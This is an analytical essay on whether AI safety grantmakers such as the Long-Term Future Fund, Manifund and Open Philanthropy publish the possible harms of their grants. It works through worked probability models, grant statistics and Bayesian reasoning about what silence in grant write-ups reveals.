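A year later, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argued that because giving is "hits-based", a few successes can prove the programme's value, but this holds only if grants can't do harm.

### SaferAI's answer about failure

SaferAI researches how to manage risks from AI and rates developers on how well they do it. Gleave gave it $100,000 in early 2025. Richardson counted this grant, too, among the less suitable ones, mainly because the organisation seemed to be growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could handle. He thought more money might achieve little until SaferAI had more capacity to manage it.

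Gleave had made the same point in his comment on Manifund. SaferAI was working on standards, ratings and policy advice at once, and he expected this to strain its managers, though the team planned to narrow its focus over the next six months. He would gladly have helped fund the next $300,000 of its plans but had only about $125,000 left. In the review he defended the grant, saying that very few policy organisations in the European Union had gained any traction and that SaferAI could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

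Richardson praised SaferAI's frank answer to the question about failure. He called it a premortem, which means imagining in advance that a project has gone wrong and asking why. SaferAI wrote that many of its team were junior, including the executive director, that its experienced members mostly came from neighbouring fields, and that AI companies were lobbying hard against the kind of standards it wanted. Richardson suspected that applicants could easily write a premortem that missed the most important downsides.

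He did not explain why, but applicants have an obvious reason to judge themselves leniently, since they are asking for money on the same page. One applicant for retroactive funding answered this question by saying that the project had been a success so far. SaferAI's answer may be better partly because SaferAI did not write it. The text refers to the organisation in the third person and reports its leadership's projections, and Manifund lets regrantors write proposals for recipients, so Gleave may have written it.

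Even this answer covers only the ways SaferAI could fail to do good. If SaferAI succeeded in getting attention for its work, a rating could make a careless company look responsible, and weak standards could give governments a reason to go no further. The question about failure does not cover these risks.

### Comments without the headings

The comments by Hubinger, Hendrycks, Kidd and Aschenbrenner all use the set headings. Gleave's comment from early 2025 covers the same four subjects in the same order. By that spring, Nanda and Chen were writing about the AI 2027 team in ordinary paragraphs. Manifund quotes the openings of 19 more recent comments on its largest projects, and none begins with the old heading about points in favour. Nanda's comment on his $200,000 grant to Forethought uses his own heading instead, "Theory of change". Two regrantors who supported Lightcone Infrastructure,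 which runs LessWrong, still mentioned possible conflicts of interest.

Regrantors kept expressing doubts after they stopped using the form. Nanda wanted the AI 2027 team to hire someone with lobbying experience, and Chen questioned its hiring plans. The only comment with an argument about harm is also free-form. But the form made it easier for readers to notice when a regrantor gave no reservations, because the regrantor had to fill in the field for reservations or leave it visibly empty. A free-form comment without reservations looks complete. Although Elmore had to explain in 2023 how her project could do harm, regrantors using the form were asked only for their main reservations, which did not have to concern harm.

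## Which harms have been given numbers

None of the grant rationales discussed so far gives a probability or size for a harm the grant might do, so none reaches "quantified" on the five-level scale. But people at the funders have published a few other numbers about harm. Most come from managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, and two from a survey about an Open Philanthropy grant programme that Ajeya Cotra announced in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023).

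| Number | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or 70 percent | Linchuan Zhang, 2023 | Rough upper limit on the chance that any action for the long-term future does more good than harm |
| Ten to one | Lawrence Chan, 2023 | How much more research achieves for its own goal than for a goal it only happens to affect |
| One quarter | Caleb Parikh, 2023 | Cost-effectiveness left in the Conjecture workshop after allowing for possible harm and for the chance that the grant changed nothing |
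| 25 of 30 people | Cotra's survey, 2023 | Respondents who thought the programme would do more good than harm, or leaned that way |
| $1 million and $5 million | Oliver Habryka, answering Cotra | Training runs he would probably accept, and one he would oppose |

Only Parikh's number concerns a single grant.

### A survey before a grant programme

Cotra wanted to pay researchers to measure what systems built from large language models can do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI sooner, because good measurements might reveal commercial uses, attract investment or help developers compare training methods. She thought faster progress was harmful, but expected the benefits of measurement to be larger. If very capable AI was near, the measurements would help convince people of it, and developers could tie their precautions to what their models could do. Open Philanthropy's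 early grant pages leave out the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, but Cotra made an argument about it that covers a whole programme.

Cotra also worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take an action on their own, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it, even if most of the others think it harmful. To find out whether she was that person, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risks from AI. Thirty answered. Twenty-five were positive about the programme or leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Their first reactions had been less favourable, with 16 liking the programme at once and 11 feeling torn.

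Cotra reported that 29 of the 30 respondents would not have voted to stop the programme, including four who had no idea. If those four are left out and all 17 people who did not reply are counted as opposed, there is still a majority in favour, by 25 to 18.

The survey is weaker evidence about how much harm to expect. Someone who thought the programme was 55 percent likely to do good could give the same answer as someone who was nearly certain it would. One reader also objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, had chosen the respondents herself, and would know who had answered what.

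Two of the written answers are more informative than the totals. Habryka leaned positive, but said his answer depended on what the money paid for. He thought that a $5 million run to train leading models on many kinds of game seemed bad, and that runs costing less than $1 million were probably good. A funder could turn that judgement into a spending limit. Nate Soares of MIRI had no idea whether the programme was good or bad. He thought there was a good chance that such tests would create a false sense of security, a harm that none of the Long-Term Future Fund's rationales discussed.

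### Zhang's limit and a model of coin flips

Zhang did not calculate his figure of 60 or 70 percent, and he later asked readers not to rely on it. He doubted that even ten more years of thought could raise it much above 90 percent, but he thought the true figure was meaningfully above 50 percent and called anything in between defensible.

His reason was that the benefit of any particular grant depends on many things going right. For example, a grant for research on a flaw in one kind of language model is beneficial only if the researcher comes to understand the flaw, that understanding helps safety more than it helps capabilities, and a company such as Anthropic keeps building models of that kind.

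If five things must go right and each has an 80 percent chance, the grant works with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. This is better evidence that a grant will fail than that it will do harm, because most failures might only produce research that nobody uses. Zhang needs a further reason to think that many of them would make the world worse. His examples of people who worried about AI and then sped up its development give such a reason, but they don't show how often grants have that effect.

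Zhang then asked whether many slightly favourable bets could add up to a safe one, since a grantmaker may investigate more than 100 grants in a year. He imagined each grant as a coin slightly more likely to land heads than tails, where heads does one unit of good and tails does one unit of harm. He put no numbers into this model, so the ones below are illustrative.

Let n be the number of grants, p the chance that each does good, and ρ the correlation between any two of them. The total then has

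mean = n(2p − 1)

variance = 4np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 100 independent grants and p = 0.6, the total has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 9.8. It is positive about 97 percent of the time, although each grant has a 40 percent chance of doing harm.

Grants from one fund are unlikely to be independent. Zhang gave the example of grants to bring people into the field. These might help in many ways, but if the fund is wrong about a few important things, almost all of them could advance capabilities more than alignment. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance rises to 96 × 20.8, or about 1,997, and the standard deviation to about 45. If the total is roughly normally distributed, it is positive only about 67 percent of the time.

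| Chance that one grant does good | 100 independent grants | 100 grants with correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 percent | 54 percent | 52 percent |
| 60 percent | 97 percent | 67 percent |
| 70 percent | Over 99.9 percent | 83 percent |

Making more grants does little to raise the chance of a positive total. With p = 0.6 and a correlation of 0.2, that chance stays below 68 percent even with a million grants, because a mistake that all the grants share does not average out. Funding people who disagree with one another, as Open Philanthropy says it does, helps more here than making more grants of the same kind.

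The model also treats every harm as the same size as every benefit, whereas Zhang thought one unexpectedly bad grant could cancel the good done by all the others. Suppose the 100 independent grants are joined by one more, which has a 5 percent chance of doing 500 units of harm and otherwise does nothing. If q is the chance of that harm and H is its size, the extra grant lowers the mean by qH and adds q(1 − q)H² to the variance. The mean falls from 20 to −5, and the variance rises from 96 to nearly 12,000, but the total is positive about 92 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.97).

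The fund would then be net-negative in expectation but very likely to look successful afterwards. So even with a reliable version of Zhang's percentage, a donor would also need to know how large the worst harms could be before deciding whether to give. Zhang guessed that one or a few grants were reasonably likely to dominate the total, and that the correlation between grants was high but not very close to 1.

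### Chan's ten-to-one ratio

Chan was a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund and a researcher at ARC Evals, where he worked on safety standards for AI companies. He guessed that research aimed at a goal is probably about ten times as effective as research only incidentally related to it. He was unsure of the exact multiplier and applied it only to research that isn't foundational.

At ten to one, a small grant gives little cause for concern. The fund paid $40,000 for help with papers on steering language models. This would advance capabilities about as much as a developer could by spending $4,000 directly, which is trivial next to what AI companies spend.

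But whether a side effect is small enough depends on how much harm a unit of capabilities progress does. If that harm is more than ten times the good done by a unit of safety progress, safety research is net-negative even at Chan's ratio. Chan did not estimate how the two compare, and people who disagree about the dangers of AI would give very different estimates.

The ratio also has an odd implication if it works in both directions. Suppose there are 5,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers. The safety researchers would advance capabilities as much as 10 full-time capabilities researchers, or about 0.2 percent of the total. But the capabilities researchers would advance safety as much as 500 full-time safety researchers, five times as much as the safety researchers themselves. Few people who fund safety research would accept that. The ratio must therefore vary a lot between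 kinds of research, and a funder would need to know it for the kind it is considering.

An average also hides rare cases. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Chan treated as an exception, helped make language models commercially viable. If one project in a thousand has an effect like that, that project could matter more than the small side effects of the other 999. Chan's ratio is a good reason not to worry about routine papers, but it is little help in judging a technique that every developer might adopt.

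### Manifund's return on Timaeus

Manifund's figures for Timaeus, the research group that later merged with Resolution, show how a funder can measure success with no place for harm. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats early donors to Timaeus like investors in a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, of which Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000. Manifund credited Timaeus with a fifth of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving gave Resolution in 2026:

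(0.20 × $160,000,000) / $599,700 = 53

53 × $143,000 = $7.6 million.

The comparison treats all of a year's donations as one funding round, and assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its "impact equity" every year. The result also depends on giving Timaeus a fifth of the credit for Resolution. Manifund considered 20 percent conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. At 10 percent, the stake would be worth $3.8 million, less than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting. The claim that this one grant paid for the whole programme holds if Timaeus deserves at least about 14 percent of the credit.

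A larger problem is the use of later funding as a proxy for value. Neither the share of credit nor the amount of money can be negative, so the lowest possible return is zero. By this measure, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 would score very highly because investors later gave OpenAI far more, whether or not that investment made AI more dangerous.

Later funding is not an independent check on the first donor's judgement either. According to Manifund, early public comments by Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* says that Kidd and Rachel Weinberg added money because Hubinger had funded and endorsed the project. They may all have been right, but if Hubinger had overlooked a harm, the later donations could have repeated his mistake, and correlated mistakes of this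 kind make a set of 100 grants riskier than it looks on paper.

Manifund would like a real market in which early donors sell their share of a project's impact to later ones. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* explains that people in such a market can profit if a risky project does good, but pay nothing if it does harm. If a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 20 units of harm, its expected value is −5, but a share that pays for benefits and ignores harm is worth +5.

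A participant in the discussion applied this to OpenAI. If investors saw a 10 percent chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion for OpenAI's impact, they might value it at $100 million today, even if everyone thought founding OpenAI had been net-negative. Another participant replied that ordinary companies work in much the same way, because their owners can lose only what they invested, and that this encourages people to try new things. That is a fair defence of taking risks. But a company that injures people can be sued, which lowers the value of its shares, and nothing similar would lower the value of Manifund's stake in Timaeus.

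There is still a good case for judging a regranting programme by its largest successes. If a few grants produce most of the total benefit, a careful study of hundreds of small grants could cost more than it is worth. Early money can also matter in ways unrelated to later donors. The founder of Timaeus said that Manifund's grant let the group start months sooner.

Manifund measured some of its other successes by what people did with the money. A $7,200 grant funded five weeks of research by Rob Long on whether AI systems might be conscious. He went on to found Eleos AI, which tested an Anthropic model for signs of welfare. Another grant funded the dataset of hazardous knowledge that researchers now commonly use to test unlearning. These outcomes are better evidence than a funding multiple because a critic can ask whether the work did good.

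Looking only at successes is unjustified when one grant could do as much harm as the best one did good. Funding five weeks of a researcher's time is unlikely to do that much harm, but it is more likely with an organisation that receives $160 million, as Resolution did. Manifund publishes a dashboard of all its regrants, so an outsider could list the worst ones to compare with the list of successes.

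### Models with a term for harm

Some people outside the four funders have built models in which a project can do harm. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a tool for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risks. It draws 150,000 sets of values for the uncertain quantities. For each set, it randomly selects whether the project works, does nothing or backfires. In some of the cases where the project backfires, it causes human extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

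Rethink Priorities considered the simpler method of discounting every result by the chance of failure. It preferred to model outcomes separately because this shows how likely the effort is to be wasted and allows for negative results, which Parikh's multiplier of a quarter could not produce.

A forum user reported the tool's default settings for a very large project to make AI safer. The project has a 97.3 percent chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70 percent chance that the effect is good and a 30 percent chance that it is bad. A bad effect raises the risk of extinction by 30 percent as much as a good effect would lower it. If a good effect is worth 1, the expected value is

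0.027 × (0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.0165.

Without the term for harm it would be 0.0189, so the possibility of backfiring lowers the value by about 13 percent. More generally, if r is the chance that an effect is good, B the size of a good effect and H the size of a bad one, the project is net-negative beforehand when

H / B > r / (1 − r).

If any effect a project has is 70 percent likely to be good, the bad effect has to be more than 2.3 times as large as the good one for the project's expected value to be negative. At 60 percent, the lower end of Zhang's range, it has to be more than 1.5 times as large. The chance that the project has any effect doesn't change whether its expected value is positive or negative, so a project that will probably fail isn't necessarily safe.

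A project's estimated value also depends on how much the donor dislikes risk. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes three broad kinds of risk aversion and compares projects under each. The forum user who reported the default settings found that the tool gave the AI project a negative value under nearly all of the several risk attitudes they checked. A donor who worries most about making things worse may therefore reject a grant that looks good on average.

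These outputs are unreliable. Under the default settings, the tool covers only the next thousand years, and the project would have a good effect in about 2,800 of the 150,000 cases and a bad one in about 1,200. If users choose a much longer period, humanity survives for a very long time and spreads across the galaxy in a few cases, and the average depends mainly on whether the project happened to help or backfire in those cases. Rethink Priorities found that, with a long future, the result switched between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilized only after billions of draws.

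The tool draws each quantity separately, which leaves out correlations between them. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread quickly, their expected value could become "massively negative". It also warned that a distribution of possible values can create false confidence when people have little basis for choosing it, which is a good reason to distrust the final figure. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions would have to change before a grant stopped looking worthwhile.

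### Evidence for the missing numbers

To use such a model, an AI safety funder would first need some idea of how often its grants do harm. The Long-Term Future Fund could have started with its own past grants. In August 2023 it told donors that outside investigators would compare the impact of those grants with that of Open Philanthropy's and find out which categories of grant had done best. The investigators could do both without looking for harm. The fund also warned donors that it might be less able than a larger organisation to stop grantees from spreading dangerous information or damaging the reputation of effective altruism, but it did not estimate how often this happened.

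A review of past grants could limit estimates of how common serious harm is, but it could not rule out rare harms large enough to outweigh the benefits of all the other grants. The fund's two most recent payout reports cover 468 paid grants. If investigators examined all of them and found no serious harm, the true rate would probably be below 3/468, or about 0.6 percent, by a standard rule of thumb that assumes the grants are independent and any harm would be visible. But a 0.6 percent chance of doing 500 units of harm is an average harm of 3 units per grant, while the average net benefit of a grant in the coin-flip model with p = 0.6 is only 0.2 units.

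Investigators would also need to find out what would have happened without the grant. For a technique such as activation addition, they could ask developers whether their products use it and how long the developers would otherwise have taken to find something similar.

The size of the harm is harder to establish. Even if investigators learned that a grant had brought a new model forward by a week, they would still have to judge how much harm that did. No follow-up study can measure this, and Berger and Oehlsen cite doubts about whether faster progress is harmful at all. A funder could instead publish the figure it assumes and show how much that figure would have to change before the grant did more harm than good.

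Evaluators could also record their estimates of harm before making a grant. A single negative score, like the one the Long-Term Future Fund's managers used, combines wasted money with harm to others. Evaluators could separate them by estimating how likely the grant is to harm others and how large that harm could be. If several evaluators answered before discussing the application, the fund could see where they disagreed and later check their answers against what happened.

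A funder could start with the harms that are easy to count. Before renewing a grant for a residential camp, for example, it could ask former participants whether they had been caught up in a serious conflict and whether they had left the field because of it.

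## Why harms go unwritten and what silence shows

A fund manager can worry about a harm for days without the public learning of it. The fund may reject the application, and funders seldom explain rejections. If the fund makes the grant, the grantee may object to the public write-up or ask for none at all. A different funder may also make the grant instead, under different rules.

### Refused applications

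In August 2023, Linchuan Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund warned new grantmakers and donors about adverse selection, the risk that a promising project still lacking money is one that other funders have refused. His forum post, *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), gives nine examples, most of them from his own fund. He changed details and merged some cases to keep the applicants anonymous.

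| Application | What the grantmakers learned | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research presented as new | A scientist in a neighbouring field called it a common line of inquiry | Value, honesty |
| A project with endorsements and many buzzwords | They could not tell it from ordinary research on making AI more capable | Value or harm |
| A fresh academic look at AI safety | The applicant's published work lacked rigour | Value |
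| A second grant for a researcher | The first had produced no results and no explanation | Value |
| A second grant for a researcher | The first had produced mediocre results | Value |
| Work in a sensitive field | Another funder reported serious doubts about the leader's competence | Harm |
| A promising project | An investigation found serious problems with the applicant's integrity or character | Harm |
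| A project with a few warning signs | Another funder paid before Zhang had finished checking | Possible harm |
| Projects that donors had funded early, expecting the fund to approve them | The fund had already refused several | Unclear |

The last column is an interpretation, because Zhang rarely stated what he feared. The managers may have refused the project with the buzzwords because it would speed up AI, or only because it wouldn't improve safety. His examples also can't show how often fear of harm leads to a refusal, because he chose them partly for their relevance to downside risks. He wrote that funders mostly refuse projects because the expected results don't justify the cost.

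Zhang gave several reasons for not explaining refusals in public. An assessment may include private information. Writing it up takes time, can look like an attack on someone with less power, and may lead other funders to copy a subjective judgement. People might also not apply if they expected public criticism. Applicants usually did not get detailed reasons either. Zhang once wrote fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant, but somebody persuaded him not to send it, and he later thought that was probably right.

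Some made-up numbers show how much refusals can hide. Suppose managers see a serious danger in 30 of 200 applications and refuse 27 of those 30. They fund the other 3 and 57 that look safe, and they write a rationale for one grant in twenty, roughly the Long-Term Future Fund's rate since 2022. If they choose the three grants to write about at random, the expected number of rationales about a dangerous grant is

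3 × 3/60 = 0.15.

Readers would most likely find no serious danger mentioned in any of the three rationales, although the managers had found a serious danger in 15 percent of the applications.

### Review by grantees

Grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund saw their reports before publication, and OpenAI's staff likewise saw Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017). *Challenges of transparency*, a 2014 Open Philanthropy post that also covers the charities GiveWell recommended, describes something closer to a negotiation. Discussions of a single writeup sometimes lasted weeks or months. Staff often tried to agree on a first version before making the grant, while the grantee could still walk away. Organisations could withdraw private information at any time, including the fact that they had taken part. Staff were generally hesitant to publish a text that made a grantee highly uncomfortable.

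Karnofsky defended the practice in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*. He showed a draft to anyone he named, unless they were an outright adversary, and told them when he expected to publish. He corrected errors but did not give anyone editorial control. He argued that this let him criticise people more, because the criticism was more accurate and did less damage to relationships. Open Philanthropy's 2016 criticism of MIRI supports his argument, because it remained sharp after such a review.

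But review probably removes more about harm than about failure. The engineer from the first section could accept a sentence saying that six months may be too short for her program. She has more reason to object to a sentence saying that her program may help attackers, because it could put off other donors and future employers.

Open Philanthropy also wanted to be able to write little about a grant when the grantee objected, without the short page looking extremely unusual. That works only if grants that drew no objection also get short pages, so readers can't treat a short page as a warning sign.

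### Grants left out of the reports

By the end of 2021, EA Funds had made public reports optional, because several people had said that fear of a public report kept them from applying. A manager sympathised with applicants who wanted privacy because they worried about future jobs or were seeking money for mental health support. Choosing privacy would very rarely affect the decision on an individual's application, but it might slightly lower an established organisation's chances.

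The amounts come from the Long-Term Future Fund's report for the period to April 2023 and from the later one by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. The shares are based on the money the fund paid out in each period.

| Period | Treatment | Grantees | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | No public report | 52 | $1.41 million | 11.6 percent |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | No public report | 13 | $529,819 | 9.9 percent |
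| May 2023 to March 2024 | Anonymous report | 25 | $790,251 | 14.7 percent |

In the later period, about a quarter of the money went to grantees whose names the fund withheld. There is little sign that the unreported grants were unusually large. They averaged about $27,000 in the earlier period, compared with about $37,000 for all grants, and about $41,000 in the later period, compared with about $38,000 for all grants.

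The grantees' requests removed few rationales. The fund usually publishes a rationale for one grant in twenty, so the 13 grants missing from the later report would have added less than one. The managers' choice of which grants to explain therefore leaves far more reasoning unpublished than these requests do, unless the missing grants were the ones that needed the most explanation.

Making a grant anonymous hides less than leaving it out, since the fund can still discuss the work. Zhang's entry on biotechnology security discussed the work and mentioned downside risks. He had nevertheless turned slightly against anonymous grants. He thought the fund had meant them for people with sensitive personal reasons and, less often, for confidential work on dangerous information, but some grantees now seemed to request anonymity only because a public funding source can be annoying. At least one colleague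 disagreed with his change of mind. If Zhang was right, a request for anonymity is only weak evidence that the work is dangerous.

### Grants made elsewhere

Manifund sends people with unpublishable projects to other funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds said it might ask to forward an application to private donors or other large funders if it was uncomfortable making the grant privately with its own money. A sensitive project can therefore pass from Manifund to the Long-Term Future Fund and then to a private donor who publishes nothing. The Long-Term Future Fund referred two grants worth $501,000 to other funders in the period ending April 2023, and at least two more in the following eleven months. A referral doesn't necessarily mean that a project was sensitive, because another funder may suit it better.

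The law and the funder's reputation also affect which grants a fund makes. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a manager described some grants as legally complex, such as those to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy or non-partisan advocacy. Most of the fund's grants caused its host no difficulty, but some of the manager's favourites took a disproportionate amount of time, and the manager gradually began to consider only grants the host could handle. The manager thought the host's caution was reasonable and said the successor fund could still make such grants.

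These difficulties are mostly risks to the funder and are a poor guide to risks to the world. A stipend for a mathematician working alone may need more legal work than a university grant, even if nobody could misuse the mathematics. The university grant may be legally routine but support a technique that makes AI products more attractive, which may speed up AI development. Advocacy can carry both kinds of risk, because it can get a charity into legal trouble and provoke a political backlash against AI safety. If a fund avoids advocacy, outsiders can't tell which risk it was worried about.

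A funder may also leave a risk out of its published rationale to protect itself from critics. If it writes that a grant may hasten dangerous AI, critics can quote the sentence for years. Karnofsky had come to believe that many people look for lines to quote in bad faith, and that many others never correct the first impression such quotations give them. A funder who agrees with him has reason to omit a harm that it has weighed and accepted.

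### Whether funders should say more

Publishing a suspicion can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In the case where another funder paid before Zhang had finished checking, he later became reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. If he had published them, the applicant might have spent years responding to them. A reader of Manifund's launch announcement noted that public information hurts some people more than others. For example, an employer who searches for "John Smith" may never find what was written about him, but would find it more easily if his name were rare.

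Some people also won't apply if they expect publicity. EA Funds had only anecdotes about this, but more evidence would have been hard to get because people who don't apply leave no applications to count.

Publishing can also draw attention to dangerous ideas, and a funder who explains exactly why a project is hazardous may be telling readers how to do the hazardous thing. A founder of Manifund thought that ideally almost nothing would be private, but made a possible exception for information such as how to build a bomb. However, this risk justifies few of the omissions. A Long-Term Future Fund manager said that only a small minority of requests for privacy cited dangerous information. A funder can also report that it took advice on a danger without describing the danger.

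One argument for disclosing more is that donors want to know what they are funding. One donor told EA Funds that paying for personal mental health support seemed unlikely to improve the long-term future, and that donors could not know whether a fund did this if it kept such grants private. The donor suggested publishing the total for each type of grant without names. A manager liked the idea but wanted to let grantees opt out of even very broad categories. In the same discussion, others asked whether the funds still expected donors to trust them this much after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a crypto exchange that had been a major source of effective altruist money.

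Other funders also need to know about harms. Zhang wrote that other grantmakers or private donors had later funded many of the projects in his examples. Linch's readers disagreed about how much this mattered. Austin Chen of Manifund compared funders to investors in new companies, who can afford 99 failures if the hundredth company succeeds on a huge scale. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the investment, whereas a grant might pay for combative outreach or for someone careless with dangerous information. Chen answered with two imaginary sets of 100 projects, in which all the projects not counted here achieve nothing:

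1 × 1,000 − 4 × 100 = +600

2 × 1,000 − 3 × 1,000 = −1,000.

He thought careful filtering mattered much more in the second set, where a warning that stops one bad project is worth as much as finding another great one. But he guessed that the best real projects do much more good than the worst do harm. Nobody in the discussion had data showing which set is more realistic.

Funders can also warn each other privately. By August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been doing this semi-systematically for about a year, although data protection made it hard for most applications. Chen estimated that Manifund had checked with other funders on 2 of about 20 grants. Chen thought such checks were worthwhile mainly for grants above $50,000, because they make applicants wait longer for an answer.

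A commenter, Yellow, objected that Zhang's reasons for not publishing applied just as well to private warnings, because funders could still copy one another's subjective judgements and applicants would still fear what funders said about them. Yellow wanted funders to publicly report proven plagiarism or faked data and to form their own opinions about nearly everything else. Zhang agreed that funders should judge publicly available work for themselves, but he wanted to pass on what they could not easily check, such as an expert's opinion that supposedly new research was routine, or a finding about someone's character.

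Zhang's position protects other funders better, but applicants can't correct a private warning they never hear about. When Habryka published his doubts about the EA Hotel, its founder could answer, and Habryka withdrew one of them. Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders telling each other things they would not tell the applicant, and a rule against this would solve much of the problem.

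Open explanations also help people with no stake in the grant. Several readers told Karnofsky that Open Philanthropy's published research had saved them from repeating the work, and one said it had saved months. They pointed out that as a funder gains expertise, it learns less from public comments, but others learn more from what it publishes.

A funder could tell donors more about harm, with almost no downside for anyone, by publishing totals. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected 666 of 825 applications in the eleven months to March 2024. It could have reported how many it rejected mainly because it expected harm, and how many of those involved faster AI progress, dangerous information or a person's conduct. Other funders could not use these totals to identify a risky applicant, but donors could see whether the fund's managers ever acted on such fears. The managers have already described applications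 they narrowly rejected in fictionalised form, which takes more work and gives donors less information about how common each reason is.

### What a reader can infer from silence

When a rationale doesn't mention a particular harm, readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the omission should change their estimate of whether the evaluators considered it. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often funders publish the harms they consider.

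Let d be the chance that evaluators print the harm if they considered it, and assume that they never print a harm they did not consider. If the reader starts at 50 percent, the chance that they considered it, given that the text does not mention it, is

0.5 × (1 − d) / [0.5 × (1 − d) + 0.5] = (1 − d) / (2 − d).

| Text that does not mention the harm | Chance of printing it if considered | Chance they considered it |
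|---|---|---|
| Table of names and amounts | 0 percent | 50 percent |
| Two-sentence grant page | 5 percent | 49 percent |
| Long essay | 40 percent | 38 percent |
| Answer to a direct question about harm | 90 percent | 9 percent |

Readers can't tell whether evaluators considered a harm from its absence in a table like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, because the format has no place for harms. A harm's absence from a long essay is stronger evidence that the evaluators didn't consider it, but there is still more than a one-in-three chance that they did. The last row shows the value of asking about harms directly, as Manifund did in its 2023 application form.

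The right value of d depends on the type of harm as well as the length of the text. An essay writer might include 40 percent of the minor harms they consider but only 5 percent of the harms that would embarrass the grantee or give someone a dangerous idea. Readers could then infer no more from the essay's silence about a grave harm than from the silence of a two-sentence page, even if the writer is candid about minor harms.

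The reader's initial confidence matters too. A reader who trusts Zhang's claim that the managers were conscious of the risk of advancing AI capabilities might start out 90 percent confident that they considered it for a grant where that risk is obvious. A long essay that does not mention the risk would lower that confidence only to about 84 percent.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a grant was dangerous, because evaluators can consider a harm and rightly dismiss it, or overlook a real one.

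Repeated silence is stronger evidence if the evaluators decide separately each time what to print. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a fund routinely considers a certain harm, then finds five long essays on relevant grants that never mention it. If a fund that always considered the harm had a 0.6 probability of leaving it out of each essay, it would leave it out of all five with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, so the reader's estimate should fall to about 7 percent. Five two-sentence pages that didn't mention the harm would lower the estimate only to about 44 percent. But if the fund has a standing policy, such as never writing about a grantee's character, all five silences would have the same cause, and the last four would add no evidence to the first.
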